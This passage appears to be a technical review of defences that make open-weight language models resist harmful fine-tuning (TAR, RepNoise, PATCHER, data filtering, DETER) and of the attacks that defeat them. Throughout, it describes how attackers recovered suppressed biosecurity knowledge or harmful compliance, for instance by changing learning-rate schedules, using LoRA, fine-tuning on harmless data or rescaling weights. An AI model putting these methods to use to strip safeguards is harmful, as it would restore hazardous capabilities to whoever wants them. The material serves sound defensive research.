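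Training starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. For the weapons subjects, this safeguard is random mapping, which assigns a fixed random vector to each token and trains the model so that its internal activations on hazardous text point toward those vectors. A second loss preserves the model's ability to predict harmless text. On its own, random mapping cut biosecurity accuracy from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to 61.6% on average.

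TAR then repeats this loop 750 times:

1. Draw an attack at random from T and run it for 64 steps on a copy of the model.
2. Measure the copy's loss on hazardous text that the attack didn't use.
3. Measure how well the original model still handles harmless text.
4. Update the original model to improve both results, and discard the copy.

The objective is the common template with an attack in place of t:

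minimise  λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ),  with attack drawn at random from T

L_TR is low when the safeguard still holds after the attack. L_retain plays the part of Q:

L_retain(θ) = E[ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖² ]

In this retain term, x is harmless text and L_LM is the ordinary next-word prediction loss. The vectors h_θ(x) and h₀(x) are the internal activations of the current model and of the model before tamper-resistance training. Penalising the distance between them discourages changes in how the model processes harmless text.

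For biosecurity, T contained six attacks, one for each combination of three choices of data and two step sizes. All six used the same optimiser and changed all of the model's weights.

### The first-order approximation

To improve the original weights, the defender needs to know how changing them would change the loss after the attack. By the chain rule, the exact gradient is

∇ L_TR(attack(θ)) = (I − ηH₀)(I − ηH₁) ⋯ (I − ηH_K₋₁) · g

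The vector g is the gradient of L_TR at the attacked weights. I is the identity matrix, and each H is the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss at one step. For eight billion weights, each H would have 64 quintillion entries. A program can compute the product without constructing the matrices, but it still has to work back through every step of the attack.

TAR skips this product and uses g alone. It writes the attacked weights as θ plus the displacement caused by the attack, and treats that displacement as the same for any nearby starting point. This is a first-order approximation because it ignores second derivatives.

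A model with one weight, w, shows what the approximation leaves out. Suppose the attacker's loss is lowest at w = a and each step closes 1% of the gap between w and a. If the defender moves the starting weight by one unit, the final weight moves by

0.99^K

This is 0.53 after 64 steps and 0.007 after 500. The first-order approximation sets it to 1, which ignores how much of the defender's change the attack undoes. With one weight, this only makes the gradient too large, but with billions of weights, an attack undoes changes in some directions more than in others, so the approximate gradient can also point in the wrong direction.

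The example also shows why long attacks are hard to resist. If the attacker's loss were bowl-shaped, a long enough attack would reach the minimum from any starting point. The defender has to find weights from which the attack stalls on a plateau or gets stuck elsewhere short of the minimum.

### Sixteen attacks from one run

The defender also wants to resist attacks of different lengths. A 64-step attack passes through the end points of all the shorter attacks with the same settings, so TAR measures L_TR at several points along one run, for example every four steps, and averages the gradients. This simulates 16 attacks in 64 steps of computation, whereas running them separately would take 544. The 16 results are not independent, since they all come from the same data in the same order.

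### Why TAR maximises entropy

Raising the attacker's loss, as MLAC does, worked poorly on the larger model. The standard loss for a language model is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. This loss has no upper limit, so training to raise it can become unstable. Tamirisa and colleagues capped it, but the defender's training then produced a model whose loss was very high for the attacker's first few steps and then fell quickly.

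TAR instead maximises entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible tokens. Suppose there are only four tokens and B is correct:

| Probabilities for A, B, C and D | Cross-entropy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 4.61 | 0.17 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.39 | 1.39 |

A defender who wants the attacker's loss to be high favors a model that is confidently wrong, while one who wants high entropy favors a model that gives every option equal probability. With entropy as the target, the attacker's loss eventually stayed high at all 64 simulated steps.

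Tamirisa and colleagues aim to keep the attacker's loss high throughout fine-tuning, instead of raising only its starting point. They chose entropy because it worked in experiments. It plausibly works because a model that spreads its probability evenly doesn't need to keep information about which token is correct. A model that makes the correct token consistently unlikely has to keep some of that information, and an attacker can reverse its effect, much as with MLAC's two-answer tasks.

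In one test on biosecurity text, the attacker's loss stayed above 7 for all 1,000 fine-tuning steps. When the same attack was run against LLMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge, the loss fell in fewer than 20 steps to the range where the model's knowledge returns.

### The original results

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biosecurity safeguard against 26 attacks and the other two against 24. The attacks generally ran for 500 steps, almost eight times as long as those in training, and varied the data, optimiser, step size and batch size. Two attacks in each set used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute and trains a small set of added weights. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly and includes RMU, another earlier method for removing knowledge.

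| Subject | Safeguard | Other subjects, before attack | Hazardous subject, before attack | Hazardous subject, average after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biosecurity | LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| Biosecurity | RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Biosecurity | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | None | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemical security | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
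| Cybersecurity | None | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Cybersecurity | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

Before any attack, all three biosecurity safeguards appeared about equally effective. After the attacks, the model with RMU had regained most of its lost accuracy, while the model with TAR scored only about ten points above chance. These corrected figures were published after an independent re-test found that TAR's resistance to 1,000-step attacks depended on the order of the attacker's data. In the corrected tests, TAR's resistance was consistent across data orders for about 500 steps and varied after that.

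TAR substantially reduced the model's general usefulness. Accuracy on the other subjects fell by 12.6 points for the biosecurity model and by an average of 10.6 points across the three models. With the weight on tamper resistance, λ_TR, set to 1 instead of 4, general accuracy stayed at 62.5%, but biosecurity accuracy recovered to 39.9%. Raising the weight to 4 lowered general accuracy by 7.8 points and recovered biosecurity accuracy by 4.7 points.

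Without random mapping, the initial safeguard, biosecurity accuracy was 47.3% before attack. Accuracy after attack was 35.5%, almost the same as with the safeguard. So random mapping hides the knowledge from ordinary users, and the simulated attacks make the model resist fine-tuning.

When TAR blocked an attack, the attacked model usually also did badly on harmless subjects. That is bad for an attacker who wants a working model, but it could also hurt an honest user whose data includes some hazardous text. Clean data did not cause this problem in a small test, where fine-tuning the biosecurity model on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its biosecurity accuracy only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

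TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. In the version trained for this, L_TR rewards the model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer after the attack. Five fine-tuning attacks left the TAR model complying with 63.9% of harmful test prompts, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model. Before any fine-tuning, the TAR model was easier to misuse, complying with 31.4% of the prompts compared with the chat model's 14.7%.

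### Simulating longer attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues also trained versions of TAR with 8, 16, 32 and 64 simulated steps. The longer the simulated attacks, the longer the real attacker's loss stayed on its plateau. They stopped at 64 to limit computation, because TAR runs a new attack for every update to the defended model.

PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, simulates 300 steps and reuses the result. It records the attack's total displacement of the weights, δ, and minimises

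α · L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L_safe(θ)

L_safe is low when the model gives safe answers, and α was 0.5 in the main experiments. PATCHER keeps the same δ for up to 1,000 defensive updates, so it relies more heavily than TAR on the assumption that the attack would move nearby weights by the same amount. Replacing δ more often gave better protection. After a test attack, the model complied with 18.2% of harmful prompts when δ was kept for 1,000 updates and 8.8% when it was kept for 200.

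Resistance improved quickly as the simulated attack grew from 50 to 300 steps, but lengthening it further helped less. One suggested reason is that the real attacker uses different data, so the weights change in increasingly different ways in the simulated and real attacks. The main tests were consistent with this. They used a model with 1.5 billion weights and attacks of 2,000 steps on a mixture of harmful examples and mathematics problems. The table shows the share of harmful prompts the model complied with after the attack.

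| Source of the attacker's harmful examples | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, also used in the simulated attacks | 56.0% | 18.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 37.1% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER helped most when the attacker's examples came from the same collection as the simulated ones and made little difference with Toxic-DPO.

### Adding one attack to the family

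Tamirisa and colleagues ran a patching experiment to measure how much TAR depends on its choice of T. A two-stage attack that combined hazardous and harmless text had broken earlier versions of the method, so they added a two-stage attack to training. The attack simulated in training fine-tunes on harmless text first and switches to hazardous text at a random point within the 64 steps. The test attack runs for 500 steps and, as they describe it, reverses the order, with hazardous text for the first 40% and harmless text for the rest.

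| Biosecurity accuracy after attack | Two-stage attack left out of training | Two-stage attack included |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage attacks | 58.7% | 29.7% |
| Average over all 26 attacks | 44.9% | 35.2% |

When T did not include the two-stage attack, an attacker using it recovered almost as much accuracy as attackers recovered on average from random mapping alone (61.6%), so TAR's training had achieved very little against that attacker. Including the attack in T reduced the recovered accuracy to near chance, even though the simulated version was much shorter and used the stages in a different order.

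The safeguard also became more resistant to attacks that weren't two-stage. Only two of the 26 test attacks were two-stage, and they account for 2.2 of the 9.7 points by which average accuracy fell. Average accuracy after the other 24 attacks must have dropped from about 43.8% to 35.7%. The simulated two-stage attacks start hazardous training from many slightly different sets of weights, which may have kept the safeguard from relying on one exact starting point.

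However, the final 35.2% average includes the two-stage attack, which was no longer a held-out transformation. Twenty of the 26 attacks also used a collection of biology text that appeared in training, and only two used hazardous text from a source that training had left out. The figure also averages over all 26 attacks, but an attacker free to choose among them would pick the most damaging one.

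Tamirisa and colleagues say that TAR protected unevenly against LoRA and some unfamiliar step sizes, which they say shows the method's "current sensitivity" to the attacks sampled in training. They expected later work to fix such gaps easily, citing the patching experiment. But they could patch the two-stage attack because they found it while still training the model. If an attacker finds another attack after release, the developer can strengthen only future models.

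## Does resistance to simulated fine-tuning hold against other attacks?

An attacker may not need a new kind of attack to defeat TAR. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated some of the original test attacks on the models TAR's developers had released, with the training data in a different order, and some of the repeats succeeded. They did the same for a second defence, RepNoise. They kept to the threat models the two teams had chosen, so the attacker could only fine-tune.

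RepNoise doesn't simulate an attack. It trains a chat model until its internal activations on harmful questions and answers look like random noise at every layer, which is meant to leave an attacker nothing to recover. Its objective is

minimise  L_keep − α · L_harm + β · L_noise

L_keep is the prediction loss on ordinary text. L_harm is the loss on harmful answers, which training increases because the term has a minus sign. L_noise measures how far the activations are from Gaussian noise. RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They acknowledged that an attacker could break the defense by fine-tuning with large update steps.

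### Small changes to the original attacks

Qi and colleagues changed the random seed (which sets the order of the data), then the training software, then the learning-rate schedule (how the step size changes during the attack). They also tried fine-tuning on harmless data alone. Before any attack, TAR's biosecurity model answered about 28% of the hazardous questions correctly, compared with about 70% for the undefended model.

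| Change to the attack | RepNoise | TAR, biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| New random seeds | At two of three step sizes, the best of five runs matched the undefended model's harmfulness | The best of five runs passed 60% accuracy for all three attacks |
| Standard training software | About as vulnerable as the undefended model | Attacks generally stronger and steadier |
| New learning-rate schedule | Not reported | Accuracy largely recovered in every run |
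| Harmless data only | Harmful answers largely returned after training on 100 examples | Accuracy largely recovered |

TAR's developers had reported that two of these three attacks failed completely and the third reached only about 45%. Those figures fell within the range that Qi and colleagues found, so the original results were reproducible. But each figure came from one run, and an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result.

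RepNoise's original test had no randomness because its code never shuffled the data. The code also measured the attacker's loss on the question and blank padding as well as the answer. About three quarters of the test questions had appeared in the data used to train and attack the model, so the test poorly measured how the safeguard handles unfamiliar questions. Tamirisa and colleagues had also found RepNoise weak. After their fine-tuning attacks, a RepNoise model complied with 74.5% of harmful prompts, about as many as an ordinary chat model (72.5%), although the two started from different Llama models.

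The result with harmless data is the strongest evidence against the idea that these methods remove knowledge. If a model no longer contained the information, training on text without that information couldn't bring it back. Qi and colleagues conclude that both defences at least partly hide knowledge, and they advise against calling the result "unlearning". For TAR, Qi and colleagues used harmless text of the kind its training was supposed to preserve. TAR's developers had earlier fine-tuned on economics texts and recovered almost no biosecurity accuracy, but they used different text and much smaller steps. The economics test therefore shows only that some harmless fine-tuning leaves the safeguard in place.

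### Unstable first steps

To find out why some attacks on TAR failed, Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss during training. In the failed attacks, the gradient was extremely large at the start, and the loss jumped within the first few steps. They suspect that the updates were so large that they damaged the model, leaving it unable to answer the questions whether or not it had the knowledge before the attack.

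If so, an attacker could get past TAR by preventing the early jump. The new schedule kept the first steps small to prevent that jump. The loss then fell smoothly to near zero, and the model regained most of its accuracy. The attack took about as much computation as the one it was based on.

This behaviour fits the definition of gradient masking, since the attacker's optimisation fails although a successful attack exists. The gradient was useless with many image classifiers because it was zero or misleading, whereas with TAR it seems to have been too large to follow in ordinary steps.

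Tamirisa and colleagues see the stalled loss as evidence that TAR works as intended. In one of their attacks, the model's predictions stayed close to maximum entropy for about 200 steps, which is what the defence trains for. Both explanations can be true. TAR's objective rewards any weights from which the simulated attacks fail, and they can fail because their first steps explode. The objective has no term that favours a more lasting obstacle, and the simulated attacks used only two step sizes for the biosecurity model.

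### The test set and the developers' reply

TAR's developers originally tested the biosecurity model against 28 attacks and reported the average result. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 fine-tuned the model on the same biology text with different settings. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, largely broke the safeguard, but only two of the 28 attacks used it, so the average barely reflected that failure.

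In a revised version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that resistance depended on data order and traced the problem to a fault in the data-loading software, which had been replacing their chosen random seeds with a default seed. As a result, every data order in the tests had already occurred in training, although they had meant to test against new draws from T.

Two attacks that use the same data in a different order can follow different paths, because each fine-tuning step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. After fixing the fault, the developers ran one attack five times, each with a different data order. The attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps in all five runs, then varied between runs. They report the same 500-step consistency for nearly all their attacks, which now number 26, and average each result over three seeds.

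In their paper, they originally claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps and now claim it for hundreds. Qi and colleagues ran all their attacks on TAR for 1,000 steps, so the variation they found between seeds is consistent with the revised claim. The fault doesn't explain why a different schedule made the attack succeed so reliably, or why harmless data restored the knowledge.

The developers also corrected the supposedly harmless training text, which had contained a good deal of hazardous material. The first released model scored near chance on the test questions in the standard format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the usual chat format and read its full answers. A retrained model no longer had this weakness.

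However, the retrained model often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It also lost far more general ability than multiple-choice tests had indicated. Its accuracy fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on school mathematics problems and from 54.7% to 21.1% on programming tasks. Its compliance with one set of harmful requests unrelated to the safeguard rose from 4.3% to 18.8%, perhaps because the new training had weakened its earlier refusal training.

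### Searching for the most damaging attack

Qi and colleagues examined two defences in detail. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) applied one procedure to 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It tested each model against nine attacks and made 40 attempts to find the best settings for each pairing, or 7,560 attempts in all.

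Harmfulness scores ranged from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. An attack counted only if the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the search could favour models that agree to requests but can't give useful answers. One model's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18% when the search maximised harmfulness alone.

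For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74. A form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts, was the most damaging attack for 14 of the models. It averaged 0.84, but ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples was almost as effective, at 0.82. Larger size gave no protection in a smaller test, where fine-tuning with LoRA raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.93 and the 8-billion version to 0.83.

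Most of the defended versions did little better than the original. One defence, CRL, lowered average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but under malicious attacks it averaged 0.85, the same as the original. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, the clearest improvement among the five. But before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the original. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

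These scores measure refusals, but TAR's best original results came from suppressing weapons knowledge. TAR's developers had already found it much less effective for refusals, so *TamperBench* confirms a known weakness more than it refutes their strongest claim.

Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defences themselves, using each one's default settings on three models. TAR lowered average harmfulness across the malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. With four other defences, average harmfulness stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on both models for which the paper gives this comparison. The remaining two cut the Llama models' general ability to below 10% and still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or more.

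Some of the defences had been designed for weaker attackers, so the researchers also tested a mild attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the data was harmful. They adjusted two defences to resist it. Adjusting one of them, Booster, which simulates a single fine-tuning step during training, lowered harmfulness after the mild attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. This protection did not carry over to the full-strength version of the same LoRA attack, after which every adjusted model had a harmfulness of at least 0.82.

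*TamperBench* included one attack that alters a model's internal representations while it runs, without changing its weights. This attack was comparatively mild against models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In 2026, another group of researchers bypassed safeguards trained against simulated fine-tuning without doing any fine-tuning, a kind of attack the defenders had not simulated.

### Longer simulated attacks on language models

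If defences fail because the simulated attacks are too short, simulating longer ones should help. PATCHER, from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, tests this idea by simulating 300 steps and reusing the result for many defensive updates. The paper, published in June 2026, also derives a limit on how wrong the defender's updates can be:

σ ≤ η · [ M₋ · T_test + M₊ · G · (T_test − T_train) ] + smaller terms

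σ is the error in the defender's gradient, as a share of the true gradient. T_train and T_test are the numbers of steps in the simulated and the real attack, and η is the step size. M₋ and M₊ measure how quickly the attacker's and the defender's gradients can change as the weights move, and G limits how large the attacker's gradient can be compared with the defender's.

A longer simulation shrinks only the second term in the brackets. The first term comes from ignoring second derivatives, as TAR also does, and it grows with the length of the real attack no matter how long the simulation is. The formula also assumes that the defender simulates the attack on the attacker's own data.

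Even the second term shrinks slowly. Against a real attack of 2,000 steps, increasing the simulated steps from 50 to 300 reduces T_test − T_train from 1,950 to 1,700, or about 13%. PATCHER's measured resistance improved much more than that over the same range, so the formula supports the direction of the effect but doesn't explain its size.

Reusing one simulated attack for k updates adds an error of about η² · M₋ · M₊ · T · k, where T is the attack's length. Because η is small, η² is much smaller, so a defender can reuse an attack many times before the error becomes serious.

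The table compares the resources needed to train several defences on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The last column gives the share of harmful prompts the model complied with after a 2,000-step attack. The harmful examples in that attack came from the same collection as those in PATCHER's simulations.

| Defence | Training time | Memory | Complied after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 1.00 h | 35 GB | 56.0% |
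| Booster | 3.32 h | 54 GB | 57.4% |
| TAR | 2.50 h | 71 GB | 91.2% |
| PATCHER | 2.25 h | 44 GB | 18.2% |
| PATCHER, attack and defence in parallel | 1.55 h | 91 GB | 19.0% |

The parallel version simulates attacks on one set of processors while the defence trains on another, so the attacks it trains against are slightly out of date. It also used 500 simulated steps instead of 300. On a second set of harmful prompts, it did worse than the ordinary version, with 26.1% compliance compared with 18.1%.

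TAR did much worse than ordinary safety training in this comparison. The model was much smaller than the one TAR's developers used, and a team with a rival method ran the test, so 91.2% may not be TAR's best possible result. Still, it matches *TamperBench*'s finding that TAR offers little protection for refusals.

PATCHER's protection seems to extend to new attacks of the kind it simulates in training. Each simulated attack used a fresh random sample of harmful examples, and successive attacks did less and less damage to the model's safe answers. The training also made the model harder to jailbreak. An automated search for adversarial prompts succeeded 15.0% of the time, compared with 53.5% against a model with ordinary safety training.

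PATCHER helped much less when the attacker's harmful examples came from other collections, and its protection weakened as the attacker used more examples. The paper suggests that attacks with larger datasets follow more varied paths, which a limited set of simulations covers less well.

PATCHER's main experiments repeated each attack with five random seeds, which guards against the problem with TAR's original tests. But the reported results are averages over the seeds under one standard set of attack settings, whereas Hossain and colleagues searched 40 settings for each attack and kept the worst result. The two papers' figures are therefore not directly comparable, and PATCHER could look weaker under such a search.

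### Longer simulated attacks on an image generator

The clearest test of simulation length comes from image protection. Tools such as Mist add a faint pattern to an artwork so that image generators can't edit or imitate it properly. In *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, Kang, Park and Ahn (October 2026) asked whether the developer of an open-weight generator could strengthen this protection by training the generator to respond to the pattern.

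The defense modifies the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. When the modified autoencoder receives a picture protected with Mist, it produces a high-contrast pattern instead, so an attempted edit fails. Unprotected pictures should come through almost unchanged. To undo this, an attacker fine-tunes the autoencoder on pairs of protected and clean pictures until it rebuilds both normally.

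The researchers trained two tamper-resistant versions by simulating this attack. The short version simulates three to five steps from the current weights. The long version first runs an attack through the whole training set of 3,602 paintings, records how far the weights moved, and starts its three to five steps from there. It repeats the long attack once per epoch (one pass through the training data). The versions are otherwise the same, so any difference between them comes from the longer simulation.

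The test attack used 73 Monet paintings that were not in the training set. Protection is the visible difference between an edit of a protected picture and an edit of the clean original, averaged over 100 pictures. An unmodified generator scores 0.225, so a score at or below that means the added protection is gone. Fidelity measures how closely the model rebuilds unprotected pictures compared with the original autoencoder, and higher is better.

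| Training | Protection before attack | Protection after 20 epochs of attack | Added protection gone after | Fidelity before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection only | 0.751 | 0.118 | 1 epoch | 30.9 dB |
| With short simulated attacks | 0.764 | 0.107 | 1 epoch | 29.8 dB |
| With long simulated attacks | 0.743 | 0.622 | More than 20 epochs | 25.7 dB |

Short simulations made no useful difference, while long ones preserved most of the protection. The likely reason is how far each simulation moved the weights. After ten epochs, a simulation of three to five steps had moved them only 2% to 4% as far as the real attack had, compared with 59% for the long simulation. The short version therefore prepared the model for weights very close to its starting point, which a real attack moves past almost immediately.

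A long simulation wasn't enough by itself. The training loss also penalises the model if, after the simulated attack, its version of a protected picture comes close to the clean original. Removing this penalty but keeping the long simulation reduced protection after 20 epochs from 0.622 to 0.161.

The extra resistance lowered the generator's fidelity on unprotected pictures by 5.2 dB compared with protection training alone, which means the average squared error roughly tripled. This affects everyone who uses the generator, including people with no interest in protecting artworks. Tamper-resistance training took 36 hours on one consumer graphics card, in addition to 35 hours for the initial protection. The long simulations took only 6.5 of those 36 hours.

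The size of the benefit is uncertain. A second run with identical settings kept a score of 0.495 instead of 0.622, and one of the 100 pictures was never protected in the main run. The score also doesn't show whether a model still produces the intended pattern or has begun to produce meaningless texture, as it did when the attack continued past 20 epochs.

The attack's twenty passes over 73 paintings also amount to only 1,460 pictures, fewer than the 3,602 in a single long simulation. The researchers tried one attack with fixed settings, aimed it at only part of what the defence had changed, and didn't adapt it to the defence. After the re-tests of TAR, an obvious next test is an attack with a different schedule or different data. Kang and colleagues describe the gain as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security".

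The defence also assumes that the attacker can't get an unprotected copy of the autoencoder. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is already public, so anyone can download its original autoencoder and swap it in without any training. The method could therefore help only with generators that developers release in protected form from the start.

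## Can a model resist fine-tuning without training on simulated attacks?

TAR and similar defences held up mainly against attacks close to the ones they simulated. Other methods don't simulate attacks, and instead try to give the model a property that should hinder any fine-tuning attack, such as never having learned the dangerous material.

### Leaving the dangerous text out

TAR at least partly hid knowledge that was still in the weights. A developer can try to keep such knowledge out of the weights by filtering the training data. An attacker then needs material on the subject to teach it to the model.

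*Deep Ignorance*, by a team from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filter has two steps. First, a program checks each training document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model compiled from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. About 92% of the training documents pass this check. A small classifier then scores the rest and removes those above a threshold. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document the blocklist catches, which was 8.4% of documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage.

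The team attacked the models by fine-tuning them on biology text of the kind the filter targets. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the team's best safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal response to hazardous text.

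The team found no loss of ability on tests of common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology. But these models are weaker than other open models of their size, and the tests may miss subtler effects of removing so much text.

Filtering can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The team tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. The team points out that someone who can already find the right text may gain little from the model.

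Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. The team tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The team suspects this is because a model needs precise facts to answer a technical question, but not to be toxic or comply with a harmful request.

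### Using the removed text to suppress a subject

Filters miss some documents, and a model can learn part of a subject from related text that stays in the training data. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) therefore uses some of the removed documents as examples of text the model should predict badly.

They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and used biology to check for damage to related knowledge. A classifier ranked web pages by medical content, and they removed the highest-ranked pages, which made up a fifth of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that raised the model's loss on the highest-ranked of the removed pages.

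TAR switched to maximising entropy after raising the loss worked poorly. In DETER, raising the loss gave a better trade-off than maximising entropy or any of five other objectives, at least on small models. This may be because ordinary training continues at the same time and supports useful predictions on other subjects.

To measure resistance, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions. RMU is the earlier method for removing knowledge from a finished model, applied here after filtering.

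| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and RMU | DETER | DETER compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

DETER's advantage grew with model size, but the absolute amounts of data are tiny, since two million tokens is about 0.01% of what the largest model trained on. These figures are based on how well a model predicts medical papers, which can improve partly because the model picks up their vocabulary and style. They are not comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which measured answers to questions. After a longer attack, the two largest DETER models still answered medical questions less accurately than filtered models did.

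DETER made models somewhat worse at biology. In the largest model, it raised the loss on biology questions by 0.59 relative to an unfiltered model, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone. Performance on general text was almost unaffected. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once, so the trend with size needs confirmation.

A side experiment with DETER shows why testing before an attack can mislead. Optimisers keep a running record of past gradients, and DETER normally keeps one record for ordinary training and another for suppression. When the two shared a record, the model looked much worse at medicine at the end of training, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of an attack.

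### Does removing information guarantee slow learning?

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (October 2026) argued that the amount of information a model has about a subject does not by itself guarantee anything about how quickly the model can learn it.

Their argument starts from the fact that different weights can produce exactly the same answers. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, u and v. Only the product matters, so u = v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1 give identical models with identical information. But a small gradient step changes the product in proportion to

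u² + v²

This is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second, so the second model learns about 50 times as fast at the same step size. Language models also multiply some pairs of weight matrices, which gives them the same freedom. A guarantee based only on information would have to hold for the fastest version.

Filtering a set of documents out of the training data ensures that the weights contain no information about those particular documents, but it doesn't limit what the model learns about the subject elsewhere or how quickly it can learn the rest. The order of training also matters. As a simplified model trains on more harmless examples after a harmful one, the harmful example affects its answers less and takes longer to relearn, but it can still be recovered exactly from the final weight.

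The last step grants the defender a stronger condition, that the model's output reveals nothing about the right answer. Let the input x be +1 or −1, let the right answer be x, and let the model output a·x with a = 0. The output is always zero, so it contains no information. The loss is

½(a − 1)²

and its slope at a = 0 is −1. One gradient step of size 1 takes a to 1, where every answer is correct. This tiny example is enough to rule out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't show that real filtered models learn quickly.

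To test that, Rosati and colleagues took the strictly filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They rescaled some copies without changing their answers, then fine-tuned each for 293 steps on multiple-choice biology questions from WMDP. The table shows averages over three runs, except for the last column, which gives the median.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on 100 new questions | Steps to reach 60% in training |
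|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

They conclude that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" once scaling is taken into account, but their experiment supports a weaker conclusion. By their own reasoning, the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each model, but they sped up only the filtered model and slowed down only the unfiltered one. On new questions, the faster filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered model as released, though with 100 questions and three runs, a gap that size could be chance. The attack was also short and used quiz questions, whereas the original tests used up to 10,000 steps on scientific text.

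Even so, the results show that a difference in learning speed can come partly from how the weights are scaled, so tests of a safeguard should let the attacker rescale the model first. In a single run on a much smaller model trained to forget two categories of news, rescaling cut the relearning time from 280 steps to 25.

The filtering team does not seem to have published a reply. In its original paper, the team did not claim a guarantee and acknowledged that other attacks might recover more than the ones it tried.

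An earlier paper with the same lead author, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, February 2026), had already found such an attack. It fine-tuned the strictly filtered model at two step sizes. At the larger step size, the model passed 60% on WMDP biology questions after about 126 steps, but at the smaller it had reached only 48% after 510. Nine other defences, tested on a different model, lasted 20 to 66 steps at the larger step size. The filtered model scored 41% before the attack, so some of its correct answers may have come from test-taking tricks. In *Deep Ignorance*, always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original WMDP questions, so that team used a stricter selection of questions.

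### Slowing the attacker's learning

If rescaling can make a model learn faster, a developer can also use it to make a model learn more slowly. The February paper calls this convergence-rate control. It works through the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. Where the curvature is high, a large step overshoots, so the attacker has to take smaller steps and more of them. For a bowl-shaped loss, the best general method that uses only gradients needs about

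√(2L·d² / ε)

steps. L is the maximum curvature, d is the distance from the starting weights to the solution, and ε is the error the attacker will accept. Raising L by a factor of 10,000 multiplies the number of steps by 100.

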